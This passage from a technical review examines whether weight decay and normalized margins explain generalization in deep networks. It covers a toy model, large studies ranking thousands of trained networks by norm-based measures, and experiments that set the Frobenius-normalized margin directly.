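With $n=1{,}000$ and $g=0.5$, a feature that appears in only one example, which the network has to memorize, disappears once $\lambda'$ exceeds 0.0005. A feature shared by 500 examples remains until $\lambda'$ exceeds 0.25. The logistic loss is half as steep at zero margin, so it would halve both thresholds.

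Suppose two features are each shared by 498 examples, and the network has to memorize the remaining four examples one by one. Dividing the margins by the total weight, $\sum_j c_j$, gives the following normalized margins at the global minimum. The 0.5th percentile, which Huang and Li used, skips the four memorized examples.

| $\lambda'$ | Weight spent on memorizing | Smallest normalized margin | Normalized margin, 0.5th percentile | Training accuracy |
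|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 67% | 0.083 | 0.083 | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 44% | 0.054 | 0.141 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 29% | 0.036 | 0.177 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0 | 0.250 | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0 | 0.250 | 99.6% |
| 0.3 | All weights are zero | Undefined | Undefined | None correct |

With too little weight decay, the network uses much of its weight to memorize four examples out of a thousand. Moderate decay, from 0.0005 to just under 0.25, removes this memorization and leaves the shared features intact. Stronger decay removes the shared features too.

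The smallest normalized margin is largest when the penalty vanishes, as the theorem of Wei and colleagues implies, and falls steadily as the penalty grows, while the percentile triples. A researcher could therefore report that decay raises or lowers the normalized margin of the same networks, depending on which examples the summary leaves out. In this model, the percentile rises partly because the network stops fitting the hardest training examples.

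Failing to fit the four examples does not hurt test accuracy, and may improve it, if they are mislabeled. But if they are rare, correctly labeled cases, the network will also fail on similar cases in new data. Real data sets contain features shared by 2, 20 or 200 examples, so training accuracy should decline gradually as weight decay increases, with no long plateau. Features with a small $g$ need a lot of weight to produce a given margin, so they are lost at low weight decay even when many examples share them. At $g=0.05$, for example, a feature shared by 500 examples is lost when weight decay exceeds 0.025.

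Limiting the total weight directly, which is closer to decoupled decay, gives the same pattern. The network no longer fits the four memorized examples when $\sum_j c_j$ is limited to about 25.

Depth makes the failure more abrupt. With $L$ balanced layers for a feature, the penalty for a product of norms $c$ is $\frac{\lambda'L}{2}c^{2/L}$ instead of $\lambda'c$. For $L>2$, this penalty has infinite slope at $c=0$, so a feature with zero weight stays at zero under any positive decay, even if learning it would lower the penalized loss. Whether a deep network keeps a feature can then depend on its initial weights as well as the strength of the decay.

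### Two theories from 2026

Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, analyze the whole course of training with weight decay, for a broad family of smooth networks with the square loss. Their results give a partial check on the toy model. They too need an upper limit on decay. If $f$ is the loss without the penalty, they assume that

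$$\nabla f(\theta)\cdot\theta\;\ge\;-r\,\|\nabla f(\theta)\|_2^2$$

for some constant $r$, wherever the gradient is not tiny. This keeps the weights from running off to infinity. They then require $\lambda'<1/(2r)$ and a sufficiently small learning rate, and prove that the penalized loss keeps falling until the weights come close to zero.

Wang and colleagues point out that the penalized loss can fall because the weights shrink while the training loss stays high, as in the last row of the table. To rule this out, they also assume that the weight settings that fit the data perfectly form a barrier between the starting weights and the region around zero. Gradient descent then has to come close to the barrier, where the training loss is at most of the order of the squared learning rate.

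At a perfect fit the gradient of $f$ is zero, so a step of gradient descent only multiplies the weights by $1-\alpha\lambda'$. This decay keeps pushing the network off the perfect fit, and under the theorem the network may leave the neighborhood of that fit after a finite number of steps. How long it stays matters for generalization, because the theory bounds test error partly by how much the output varies around each training example, and that variation needs time to shrink after the training loss is small. Wang and colleagues propose this as an explanation for grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after the network has fitted its training data.

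In both the toy model and this theory, excessive decay shrinks the weights toward zero, past any good fit, but the two give different formulas for the limit on decay. The theory's limit, $1/(2r)$, is sufficient for a proof but need not be the point where fitting breaks down. It depends on the shape of the loss, not on how many examples share a feature, and the theory does not confirm the threshold $kg/n$ outside the toy setting. The theory also tracks the variation of the output directly, so it can explain a benefit of decay without using normalized margins.

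Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, gives a different reason why small weights might generalize. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Musat considers transformers that apply the same block repeatedly and store every weight as a multiple of a fixed number $\delta$. For functions of growing complexity, the smallest weight norm that suffices to compute the function satisfies

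$$\min\frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p}\;\sim\;\frac{K}{\log_2K},$$

where $\|\theta\|_p^p$ is the sum of the absolute weights raised to the power $p$, and $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. If every nonzero weight is $\pm\delta$, the left side simply counts them. A function whose shortest program takes a million bits would need about 50,000. The logarithm appears because most of the information lies in where the nonzero weights are, and naming a position takes a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the network's size.

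Minimizing the norm would then amount to searching for the simplest program that fits the data. This requires fixed precision, which ensures that every nonzero weight has magnitude at least $\delta$. The network therefore cannot lower its norm by scaling down all its weights, and the norm is meaningful without being compared with a margin. Musat proves the equivalence only for global optima, and gradient descent with weight decay may stop far from them.

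## Observation: how well norms and margins track test error across trained networks

Researchers test normalized margins by training many networks, computing the measure for each, and comparing it with the test error or the generalization gap. They need these experiments because the theorems don't settle how networks can differ for the measure to still rank them correctly. Early studies compared a few networks that differed in one way, and normalized margins looked like good predictors. But in later studies of thousands of networks that differed in many ways, the spectral version ranked most pairs in the wrong order.

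### Different labels and different data sets

In their 2017 experiments with AlexNet, Bartlett and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent and, apart from a separate test of weight decay, no regularization. They kept the same settings for every data set. For each training example they plotted

$$\frac{\gamma(x,y)}{R_w\,\|X\|_2/n},$$

which is the margin divided by the main term of their bound, without the logarithms. The further right the distribution lies, the smaller the bound.

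Data sets with lower test error mostly had larger margins. The margins for MNIST, where many methods reach about 1% test error, all lay far to the right of those for CIFAR-10. Randomizing the MNIST labels moved its margins to the left of those for CIFAR-10 with true labels, and slightly to the left of those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, had margins about as small as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues call this consistent with the large test error they saw on CIFAR-100. But similar margins don't guarantee similar generalization, because a network trained on the true CIFAR-100 labels can do better than guessing on new images, while a network trained on random labels cannot.

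During training, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalization gap had leveled off, while the distribution of normalized margins settled.

All these comparisons between data sets change the task, but someone choosing between networks usually has one task and varies the network. Jiang and colleagues warned in 2019 that training with different shares of random labels changes the data artificially, so conclusions from such experiments may not carry over to typical cases.

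### Different solutions to the same task

In 2018 Liao and colleagues compared networks after normalizing their weights and found a strong linear relationship between training and test cross-entropy late in training, according to Zhu, Huang and Yao (2018) in *Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks*.

This is a statement about average normalized margins. For two classes, an example with normalized margin $m$ has a cross-entropy of $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. Normalized margins in deep networks tend to be tiny, and for small $m$

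$$\ln(1+e^{-m})\approx\ln 2-\frac m2 .$$

The average loss of the normalized network is then about $\ln 2$ minus half its average normalized margin. A linear relationship between the training and test losses means that the average normalized margin on the training data predicts the average on the test data. The training average doesn't necessarily predict the test error, which depends only on how many test margins are negative.

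*Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) directly compared margins with test error in 100 convolutional networks, using a two-class data set of 10,000 images. The standard deviation of the starting weights varied across networks from 0.01 to 0.05, which led to solutions with different test errors. Networks with lower test error had larger normalized margins. The area under the curve of sorted margins, which equals the average margin times the number of examples, predicted test error well.

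Only the size of the starting weights varied here, which can affect the normalized margin independently of generalization. As the theory of weight decay showed, starting weights that don't help fit the data still count in the margin's denominator. Larger starting weights may therefore have separately lowered the normalized margin and raised the test error.

### Breiman's dilemma

In 1999 Leo Breiman showed that larger margins can go with higher test error. AdaBoost combines many simple classifiers into one, and a popular explanation for its success was that it enlarges the margins. Breiman designed an algorithm called arc-gv to enlarge them further. In one example, arc-gv had larger margins than AdaBoost across the whole training set but made more errors on new data.

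Zhu and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks in 2018. They randomly permuted 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels, trained a five-layer convolutional network, and tracked its spectrally normalized margins. With 50 channels per layer, the network had 92,610 parameters. Its test error started to rise after about 10 epochs, while its training error kept falling to zero. The low normalized margins improved throughout. The high ones, such as the 80th percentile, rose for about 10 epochs and then fell, so an experimenter could have used them to decide when to stop training.

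With 400 channels and about 5.8 million parameters, the network overfitted in a similar way, but this time the low and high margins both improved throughout training, so the overfitting could not be detected from the training margins.

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by how expressive each network is. Training can raise all the normalized margins of a wide network at once, but in a narrow network it can raise the low ones only by lowering the high ones. Their bound on test error treats the complexity of the normalized network as a constant, so the only term that changes during training is the share of training examples with normalized margin below $\gamma$. They expect this share to track the test error only if the network is not too expressive for the data.

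That restriction is serious because normalized margins were supposed to explain why very expressive networks generalize. The experiment also counts against measures based on low-percentile margins. These margins improved in both networks, so they would not have revealed the overfitting even in the narrow one.

### Predicting the gap by regression

The first large study gave margins their best result. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, estimated how far each training example lies from the decision boundary, both at the input and at three hidden layers. If $k$ is the highest-scoring wrong class, their estimate is

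$$d=\frac{f(x)_y-f(x)_k}{\|\nabla f(x)_y-\nabla f(x)_k\|_2},$$

where the gradient is taken with respect to the signals at the chosen layer. They then divided $d$ by the spread of those signals across the training set.

This quantity divides by the slope of the network around one example instead of the size of its weights, so it is not a normalized margin in the sense used here. At the input, the slope is at most $\sqrt2$ times the product of spectral norms, so $d$ before the second division is at least the spectrally normalized margin divided by $\sqrt2$, and it can be much larger.

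Jiang and colleagues summarized the distances at each layer by five numbers (the quartiles and two measures of the extremes), took logarithms, and fitted a linear regression to the generalization gap. For comparison, they did the same with the output margins divided by Bartlett and colleagues' spectral complexity. The table below shows the results for 216 nine-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The second column gives the adjusted $R^2$, the share of the variation in the gap that the regression explains, corrected for the number of inputs. The third gives $R^2$ on networks left out of the fit.

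| Inputs to the regression | Adjusted $R^2$ | $R^2$ on held-out networks | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances at four layers | 0.94 | 0.90 | 3.9 |
| Same, without dividing by the spread | 0.89 | 0.86 | 4.5 |
| Distances at the best single layer | 0.86 | 0.84 | 4.7 |
| Spectrally normalized output margins | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5.9 |

The best single-layer regression uses five numbers, as the spectral margins do, so its advantage doesn't come from having more inputs. For residual networks, which have skip connections, the four-layer regression reached an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on CIFAR-100. Jiang and colleagues didn't test the spectral margins on residual networks because it was unclear how to apply the bound to them. They released all 756 trained networks as a data set called DEMOGEN, described in Google Research's *Predicting the Generalization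 Gap in Deep Neural Networks*.

The regression on the spectrally normalized margin reaches an $R^2$ of 0.73, but its coefficients are fitted, including their signs, so the $R^2$ would be just as high if larger normalized margins went with larger generalization gaps.

The networks also fitted their training data to different degrees. To get a wide range of gaps between training and test accuracy, Jiang and colleagues trained some networks with strong weight decay, which narrows the gap by lowering training accuracy. On CIFAR-100 the smallest gap was 1 point and no network exceeded 73% test accuracy, so at least one network misclassified 26% or more of its training images. Such a network has a small gap because it fits its training data poorly, and a measure that detects this can predict the gap without predicting test accuracy.

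### Ranking 2,187 networks

The 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues addressed both problems. They fixed each measure's formula in advance, so a measure had to correlate with generalization in the right direction, and they required all networks to fit the training data about equally well.

They trained $3^7=2{,}187$ networks on CIFAR-10, using three choices for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. They later repeated the whole experiment five times and ran it once on photographed house numbers (SVHN). They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy reached 0.01 and discarded those that never reached it. Since nearly all the remaining networks had a training accuracy above 99%, ranking them by generalization gap is almost the same as ranking them by test error.

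They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. Take every pair of networks and check whether the one with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap. Then

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}-\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}} .$$

If three networks have gaps of 10, 12 and 15 points and a measure gives them the values 1, 3 and 2, two pairs are in the right order and one is not, so $\tau=1/3$. A perfect ranking scores 1, a fully reversed one scores $-1$, and a random one scores about 0. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

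An overall $\tau$ can be misleading when one setting has a large effect. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that reflects depth and is otherwise random would score 0.362. For each setting, they therefore also computed $\tau$ within groups of three networks that differ only in that setting, and averaged it over the groups. $\Psi$ is the mean of these averages over the seven settings, and the depth-only measure scores 0.11 on it.

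The table shows four of the seven settings. Each "over margin" measure is the inverse of a normalized margin, so a positive score means larger normalized margins go with smaller gaps. The last row ranks networks by the setting itself, assuming that a higher learning rate, more dropout, more depth or more decay narrows the gap.

| Measure | Learning rate | Dropout | Depth | Weight decay | Overall $\tau$ | $\Psi$ |
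|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral complexity over margin | −0.665 | −0.762 | −0.908 | −0.073 | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Spectral product | −0.722 | −0.724 | −0.909 | −0.142 | −0.559 | −0.482 |
| Spectral product over margin | −0.702 | −0.782 | −0.907 | −0.148 | −0.570 | −0.456 |
| Frobenius product | 0.538 | −0.199 | −0.909 | 0.731 | −0.297 | 0.117 |
| Frobenius product over margin | 0.579 | −0.291 | −0.907 | 0.739 | −0.295 | 0.130 |
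| Same, adjusted for depth | 0.598 | −0.369 | 0.882 | 0.738 | 0.391 | 0.381 |
| Squared path norm | 0.049 | 0.270 | 0.934 | 0.338 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Squared path norm over margin | 0.216 | −0.202 | 0.919 | 0.210 | 0.372 | 0.275 |
| Inverse raw margin | 0.234 | −0.593 | 0.758 | −0.211 | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.762 | 0.148 | 0.824 | 0.741 | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| The setting itself | 0.733 | 0.969 | 0.909 | 0.735 | | |

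The tables in the 2019 paper disagree on two of these rows. The main text and the appendix give the inverse raw margin opposite signs. The signs above come from the main text and fit how the other scores change when the margin is included in the formula. For the path norm over margin, the single-run figures in the appendix don't match the averages over five repetitions, so the table above uses the averages.

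This study uses a version of spectral complexity for convolutional networks, with Frobenius norms in the correction factor. Its score of −0.537 already includes the division by the margin, so it is evidence against the spectrally normalized margin as well as the norm. In about 77% of pairs, the network with the *smaller* normalized margin had the smaller gap. On SVHN the score was −0.616.

The 2019 study varied the network and kept the labels fixed, while Bartlett and colleagues did the reverse in 2017, so the two sets of results may not conflict even though they seem to.

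### Why depth matters so much

Depth explains much of the failure. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in this study, but a product over more layers tends to be larger. Both products therefore ranked networks of different depth almost exactly backwards.

The depth-adjusted measures replace the product $P$ of the squared norms over $L$ layers by $L\,P^{1/L}$, after dividing $P$ by the squared margin where the margin is included. This changes the Frobenius score for depth from −0.907 to 0.882. Suppose a network with 7 layers has a squared norm of 10 in each layer and one with 25 layers has 2.5 in each. The second network has the larger product, about $9\times10^9$ compared with $10^7$, but the smaller adjusted value, 62.5 compared with 70. The bounds contain the product without the root, so the version that ranks depth correctly has less theoretical support.

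The spectral product would be a poor measure even without the depth comparisons, because it also scored about −0.7 or lower when only the learning rate or only dropout changed. Dropout narrows the generalization gap but seems to increase the norms, which makes most of the norm-based measures worse predictors.

The path norm does better. Its overall score of 0.373 is barely above the depth-only measure's 0.362, but its $\Psi$ of 0.311 is far higher than 0.11, and its score was positive for every setting. On SVHN its overall score was 0.563. Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by their true gaps plus random noise, which scored 0.438 when the noise had a standard deviation of 5 points and 0.241 when it had 10. Ranking by the path norm is therefore about as good as ranking by the true gaps with 5 to 10 points of noise. The study used the squared path norm, which has no generalization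 guarantee independent of width.

The best measure in the table is how much the weights can change, in proportion to their size and in the most damaging direction found, before the training error reaches 10%. This is neither a norm nor a margin. Networks that tolerated larger weight changes tended to generalize better.

Jiang and colleagues also scored each measure from 0 to 1 by how much it reduces uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger gap. The score ignores whether the measure rises or falls with the gap. Spectral complexity scored 0.219, but only 0.081 once the networks' depths were known. In the hardest case they tested, with up to two settings known, it scored 0.036, compared with 0.024 for the path norm and 0.054 for the best sharpness measure. Spectral complexity is therefore informative, mostly because it reflects depth, but it tends to be higher in networks with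 smaller gaps, the reverse of what it should predict.

### When only weight decay changes

The choice of norm matters most in the weight decay column. The Frobenius product over margin scored 0.739, the path norm over margin 0.210 and the spectral product over margin −0.148. The near-zero spectral score fits the earlier AlexNet result, where weight decay did not visibly shift the spectrally normalized margins.

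Ranking the networks by their decay setting alone scores 0.735, and once we know which network had more decay, the Frobenius-normalized margin adds almost nothing to the ranking. The Frobenius score is therefore weaker support than it seems for the idea that decay works through the normalized margin. Part of the Frobenius-normalized margin's advantage over the path norm could also come from the rescaling of hidden units that decay causes.

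Another row of the appendix suggests why the two layer norms behave so differently. Jiang and colleagues computed the squared ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm for each layer and summed the ratios. The sum is small when the weight matrices are close to low rank, with a few directions dominating each one. It scored 0.665 when only decay changed. Stronger decay may thus have shrunk the weaker directions of each matrix and left the strongest mostly unchanged, which would lower the Frobenius norm much more than the spectral norm. This explanation would agree with the theoretical result that decay favors low rank, and it does not involve the margin.

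The raw margin moved the other way. Its inverse scored −0.211, so networks with smaller raw margins had slightly smaller gaps.

### What the stopping rule does to the test

Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a fixed cross-entropy because some networks train faster than others. If they had stopped after a fixed number of epochs instead, the faster networks would have fitted the data more closely, and training loss alone could have predicted much of the generalization gap.

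The rule also constrains the margins. If all examples had the same margin and all nine wrong classes the same score, a cross-entropy of 0.01 would mean a margin of about 6.8. Real margins vary, but the 10th percentile cannot be below 2.25, because the lowest tenth of the examples would then alone push the average loss above 0.01. The 10th percentile has no strict upper limit, because a few badly fitted examples can account for most of the loss.

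Because the margins are so constrained, the measures differ mainly through their norms. In the table, dividing by the margin changes the overall score of the spectral product by 0.011, that of the Frobenius product by 0.002 and that of the path norm by 0.001. The study is a fair test of normalized margins at equal loss, since a smaller norm with the same margin gives a larger normalized margin. It provides little evidence about networks whose margins differ because some trained for longer.

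The rule also limits what the study can show about weight decay. It would discard any network whose decay was strong enough to keep it from fitting its data, so the study cannot show the harm from too much decay. Early stopping also gives decay less time to act. When Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a cross-entropy of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the score for ranking by the decay setting fell from 0.735 to 0.463, and the score for the Frobenius product over margin fell from 0.739 to 0.373.

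### The worst case instead of the average

An average can hide settings in which a measure always fails. In 2020 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Alexandre Drouin and colleagues looked for such failures in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, training set size and data set (CIFAR-10 or SVHN), each from 10 random starts. They compared combinations that differed in only one setting, such as a depth of 3 blocks against 4. For each comparison they computed the share of network pairs that a measure ranks in the wrong order, leaving out pairs whose generalization gaps were too close to tell apart on the test set.

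The study covered 24 measures and more than 1.6 million pairs. Every measure, including the sharpness measures, had at least one comparison in which it ranked all the pairs wrongly.

The results varied with what changed:

- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.
- **Training set size.** Most measures got the direction right. They all contain a factor of $1/\sqrt n$, which helps, but some Frobenius measures grew fast enough to cancel it, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
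- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most comparisons. On CIFAR-10 none was much better than a coin flip even on average, although several had ranked depth well in the 2019 study.
- **Width.** The gap hardly changed with width, so only 328 of 4,000 comparisons were clear enough to use. Every measure had a worst-case error close to 100% on these.

The disagreement about depth shows how much these scores depend on which networks a study includes. Most of the 2019 networks used dropout and none of the 2020 networks did. In both studies, the path norm did well on average and the spectral product did badly. On SVHN alone, the path-norm measures showed strong signs of robustness.

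Whether a measure should have to succeed in every comparison depends on the purpose. Dziugaite and colleagues use this strict standard because they want to test theories, and they argue that a theory is only as strong as its weakest part. Someone choosing between two networks might accept a measure that is usually right. The path norm meets this looser standard but fails the strict one, while the spectrally normalized margin fails both.

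The 2020 study also stopped training at a cross-entropy of 0.01. It used no weight decay, so it does not check the weight decay scores from 2019.

### Contests and later work

After the 2019 study, Jiang and others organized a contest called Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, where participants proposed measures for ranking networks. *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (2021) reports that several entries did far better than the conventional baselines, but none was based on a rigorous generalization bound. The paper proposes a different way to normalize margins, based on how much samples of the data vary, to get both good predictions and a proven bound.

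Recent papers have not strengthened the case for norms. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) concludes that norms alone have not been enough to explain generalization in overparameterized networks, and that combining the sharpness of the loss with the noise in the gradients is more promising. The paper describes the 2019 result for spectral measures as a limited correlation, but the correlation was substantial and had the wrong sign.

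Margins have tracked test error somewhat better than norms, provided more than the smallest margin is considered. *Position*, the 2025 paper that calls many generalization measures fragile, says that models of the whole margin distribution predict generalization better than the minimum margin alone. It recommends using generalization measures to compare networks, since their guarantees are rarely tight enough to use. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* includes inverse margins, spectral products and path norms among the measures it tests as predictors of error on test data that differ systematically from the training data.

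### Why correlation leaves the cause open

If changing a setting raises the normalized margin and lowers the test error, the larger margin may have lowered the error, or the setting may have affected the two separately. Jiang and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by checking whether a measure stays informative once some of the settings are known. They could not hold all seven settings fixed at once, because the remaining networks would have had identical settings, leaving nothing to compare.

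Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine to show how a norm can track test error without causing it. This method finds the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A short vector gives a good bound on the test error, but its length results from how well separated the classes are, and doubling it after training changes no predictions. Normalized margins are unaffected by such rescaling, but they can also reflect how separable the data is. Networks trained on MNIST have large normalized margins and low test error because the digits are easy to tell apart.

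The Frobenius score for weight decay has the same weakness. Networks trained with more decay had both larger Frobenius-normalized margins and smaller generalization gaps. This would happen if the larger margins caused the smaller gaps, but also if decay improved generalization in some other way and increased the margins as a side effect. Separating the two explanations requires changing the normalized margin directly while keeping the decay setting fixed.

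## Intervention: setting the normalized margin directly

Setting the normalized margin to a chosen value and measuring test accuracy is a stronger test than looking for a correlation. If accuracy changes with the chosen value while the rest of the procedure stays the same, a shared cause such as the learning rate cannot explain the link. If two networks have the same normalized margins but very different accuracy, something else must explain the difference. Weight decay is a weaker tool because it changes the margin only indirectly.

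In 2022, Farhang and colleagues tested whether the normalized margin always controls generalization and whether it ever does. A single counterexample can refute the first claim, and a single good example can support the second.

### The recipe

Suppose layer $l$ turns $d_{l-1}$ numbers into $d_l$ numbers, so that $d_0$ is the number of inputs. Farhang and colleagues control the Frobenius-normalized margin, which they define with extra factors for the layer sizes:

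$$\bar\gamma_F=\gamma(x,y)\cdot\frac{\sqrt{d_0}}{\|x\|_2}\cdot\prod_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\sqrt{d_l}}{\|W_l\|_F}.$$

The recipe has three steps:

1. **Put the inputs on a sphere.** Rescale every input to length $\sqrt{d_0}$. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so its length becomes 28.
2. **Aim for a chosen margin.** Minimize the square loss $\sum_i\|f(x_i)-\alpha_i y_i\|^2$, where $y_i$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. At zero loss the correct class scores $\alpha_i$ and every other class scores 0, so the margin is exactly $\alpha_i$.
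3. **Reset the weights after every update.** Multiply each weight matrix by $\sqrt{d_l}/\|W_l\|_F$, which returns its Frobenius norm to $\sqrt{d_l}$.

The first and third steps make every fraction in the formula equal to 1, so the normalized margin equals the raw margin, which the second step sets. Each example can have its own target margin, so the experimenter controls the whole distribution of margins. Cross-entropy would not work here because it sets no target for the margin.

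The control is exact only if the loss reaches zero, and only for the Frobenius version. The spectral norm of each layer can still vary within the limits that the Frobenius norm sets. For the third step, Farhang and colleagues used an optimizer called Nero, which also constrains each row of a weight matrix to have unit length and entries that sum to zero.

### Large margins on random labels

Farhang and colleagues first repeated the 2017 comparison of true and random labels on a small scale. They trained five-layer networks of width 5,000 on 1,000 MNIST images, without resetting the weights, and set the target margin to 1 for the true labels and 10 for the random ones. The network trained on true labels reached 81% test accuracy (88% in the paper's appendix), and the one trained on random labels 8.3%. As in 2017, the network trained on true labels had the larger spectrally normalized margins.

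They then added the third step and raised the target for the random labels to 100. The network trained on random labels now had the larger spectrally normalized margins, but its test accuracy was 10%, compared with 81% for the other network.

Fixed norms leave plenty of room for a target margin of 100, since the upper bound they place on this network's scores is $28\cdot5{,}000^2$, or 700 million.

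The reversal is consistent with the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, which gives an upper limit on the error. The network with random labels is wrong on about 90% of new examples, so its bound must be at least about 90%. The network with true labels has smaller normalized margins, so its bound must be at least as high, although its error is 19%. Both bounds hold, but neither is informative. The bound fails as a way to rank networks because a higher upper limit does not imply a higher error.

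The experiment is also artificial, since Farhang and colleagues chose a target 100 times as large for the random labels. In ordinary training nobody chooses the targets, and labels that are harder to fit may well lead to smaller normalized margins. The 2017 ordering can therefore correctly describe ordinary training even if the margins don't cause the difference in accuracy.

### Twin networks

In a second group of experiments, Farhang and colleagues built pairs of networks, which they call twins, with nearly equal margins. One pair consisted of two-layer networks with 2,048 hidden units. Both fitted the same 500 correctly labeled MNIST images at the same target margin, but one also had to fit 1,000 more images with random labels. Their Frobenius-normalized margins on the 500 shared images were similar, but the twin trained without random labels reached 81% test accuracy and the other reached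 35%.

A uniform convergence bound computed from the 500 shared images also applies to the twin that fitted the random labels, so its bound on that twin's error must be at least 65%. If it depends only on the Frobenius-normalized margins, its value for the ordinary twin must be roughly the same, which is more than three times that twin's actual error.

Tests with 1,000 random labels leave open whether margins can rank networks trained on clean data. The other kind of twin partly answers this, because both networks have the same clean training set. Farhang and colleagues drew random weights with fixed Frobenius norms until a seven-layer network classified five MNIST images correctly. They then used gradient descent to train a second network to give the same outputs on those images. The margins agreed to within 0.006%, but at some widths the average test accuracy over 1,000 pairs differed significantly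 between the two methods. Farhang and colleagues suggest that the methods' implicit biases cause the difference.

The training set had to be tiny because random sampling soon needs too many attempts as the set grows. If each guess has an even chance of being right, fitting five two-class examples takes about 32 attempts, and fitting 32 examples takes about 4 billion.

Later work supports the result for small training sets. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared 2,000 randomly sampled image networks with 2,000 trained ones on 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. With standard starting weights, the trained networks averaged 96.3% test accuracy, while the sampled ones stayed at about 83%. The trained networks also had larger normalized margins, which could have explained the gap. But when Peleg and Hein stopped training after one epoch,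 the two groups had similar margins, and at equal normalized loss (the cross-entropy of the normalized margins) the trained networks were still more accurate.

Peleg and Hein also found that such comparisons can depend on the denominator. At a fixed normalized loss, wider sampled networks were more accurate when the margins were divided by the product of Frobenius norms, but less accurate when the margins were divided by the steepest slope of the network's output measured on the data. The Frobenius product overstates that slope by more when the weight matrices have higher rank, so it is a poor basis for comparing networks of different widths. Farhang and colleagues avoided this problem by matching networks of the same architecture.

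The gap in test accuracy between sampled and trained networks may be largest for the tiny data sets that sampling requires. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated the typical test accuracy of all weight settings that fit a training set. They used networks whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$ and a sampling technique from physics that can handle more data. With 30 MNIST images, the typical setting for their base network reached 28.5% and gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 images, they reached 75.0% and 88.5%. Gradient descent's advantage also shrank in most of their other comparisons. They did not match the margins of the sampled and trained networks, so larger margins may account for part of the advantage.

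### Where accuracy follows the normalized margin

The same 2022 paper contains the best experimental evidence in favor of the normalized margin. Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 correctly labeled MNIST images in three ways:

- They varied the size of the starting weights and kept the target margin at 1.
- They varied the target margin and kept the size of the starting weights fixed, without resetting the weights during training.
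- They varied the Frobenius-normalized margin directly with the full recipe.

They then plotted test accuracy against the target margin divided by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. The three curves closely overlapped, and accuracy rose with the normalized margin. Earlier work had shown that changing the size of the starting weights can move a network from good accuracy to chance. That size therefore seems to matter largely through its effect on the normalized margin.

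However, all three interventions also change the size of the target relative to the untrained network's random scores. Larger starting weights increase those scores, and a larger target makes them smaller by comparison. The experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of the normalized margin from the effect of how far training must move the network from its random starting function. They also cover only shallow networks and one easy data set.

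### The Gaussian-process model

Farhang and colleagues explain both the failures and the success with a model in which the normalized margin is a signal-to-noise ratio. Draw every weight in layer $l$ at random from a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2/d_{l-1}$, and let the layers become infinitely wide. The outputs then follow a Gaussian process, which means that the outputs for any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Now keep only the functions that give every training example its label, $+1$ or $-1$, times $\gamma$. At a new input $x$, the outputs of these functions follow

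$$\mathcal N\big(\gamma\,a(x),\;\tau^{2L}\,b(x)^2\big).$$

Both $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ depend on the training inputs and the new input, and $a(x)$ also depends on the labels. Neither depends on $\gamma$ or $\tau$. The signal is $\gamma\,a(x)$, the average prediction of all functions that fit the data. The noise is the variation left by the random weights, and its standard deviation is $\tau^L b(x)$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore proportional to $\gamma/\tau^L$.

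This is the model's version of the Frobenius-normalized margin. A matrix with $d_l d_{l-1}$ random entries of variance $\tau^2/d_{l-1}$ has a Frobenius norm of about $\tau\sqrt{d_l}$, so the product of the factors $\|W_l\|_F/\sqrt{d_l}$ is about $\tau^L$.

The probability that one random function agrees with the average prediction at $x$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\tau^L}\cdot\frac{|a(x)|}{b(x)}\right),$$

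where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $|a(x)|/b(x)=0.5$, this probability is 52% at a normalized margin of 0.1, 69% at 1 and 98% at 4. A larger normalized margin thus makes the network follow the average prediction more closely, but it does not improve that prediction. With true labels, the average prediction is usually right, so accuracy rises with the margin. With random labels, it is no better than a guess, and a margin of 100 only makes the network follow the guess more reliably.

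The model leads to a prediction that Farhang and colleagues could test. Averaging the outputs of $N$ independent functions divides the variance of the noise by $N$, which has the same effect on the signal-to-noise ratio as multiplying the normalized margin by $\sqrt N$. Averaging 100 functions with a normalized margin of 0.1 should therefore work as well as one function with a normalized margin of 1.

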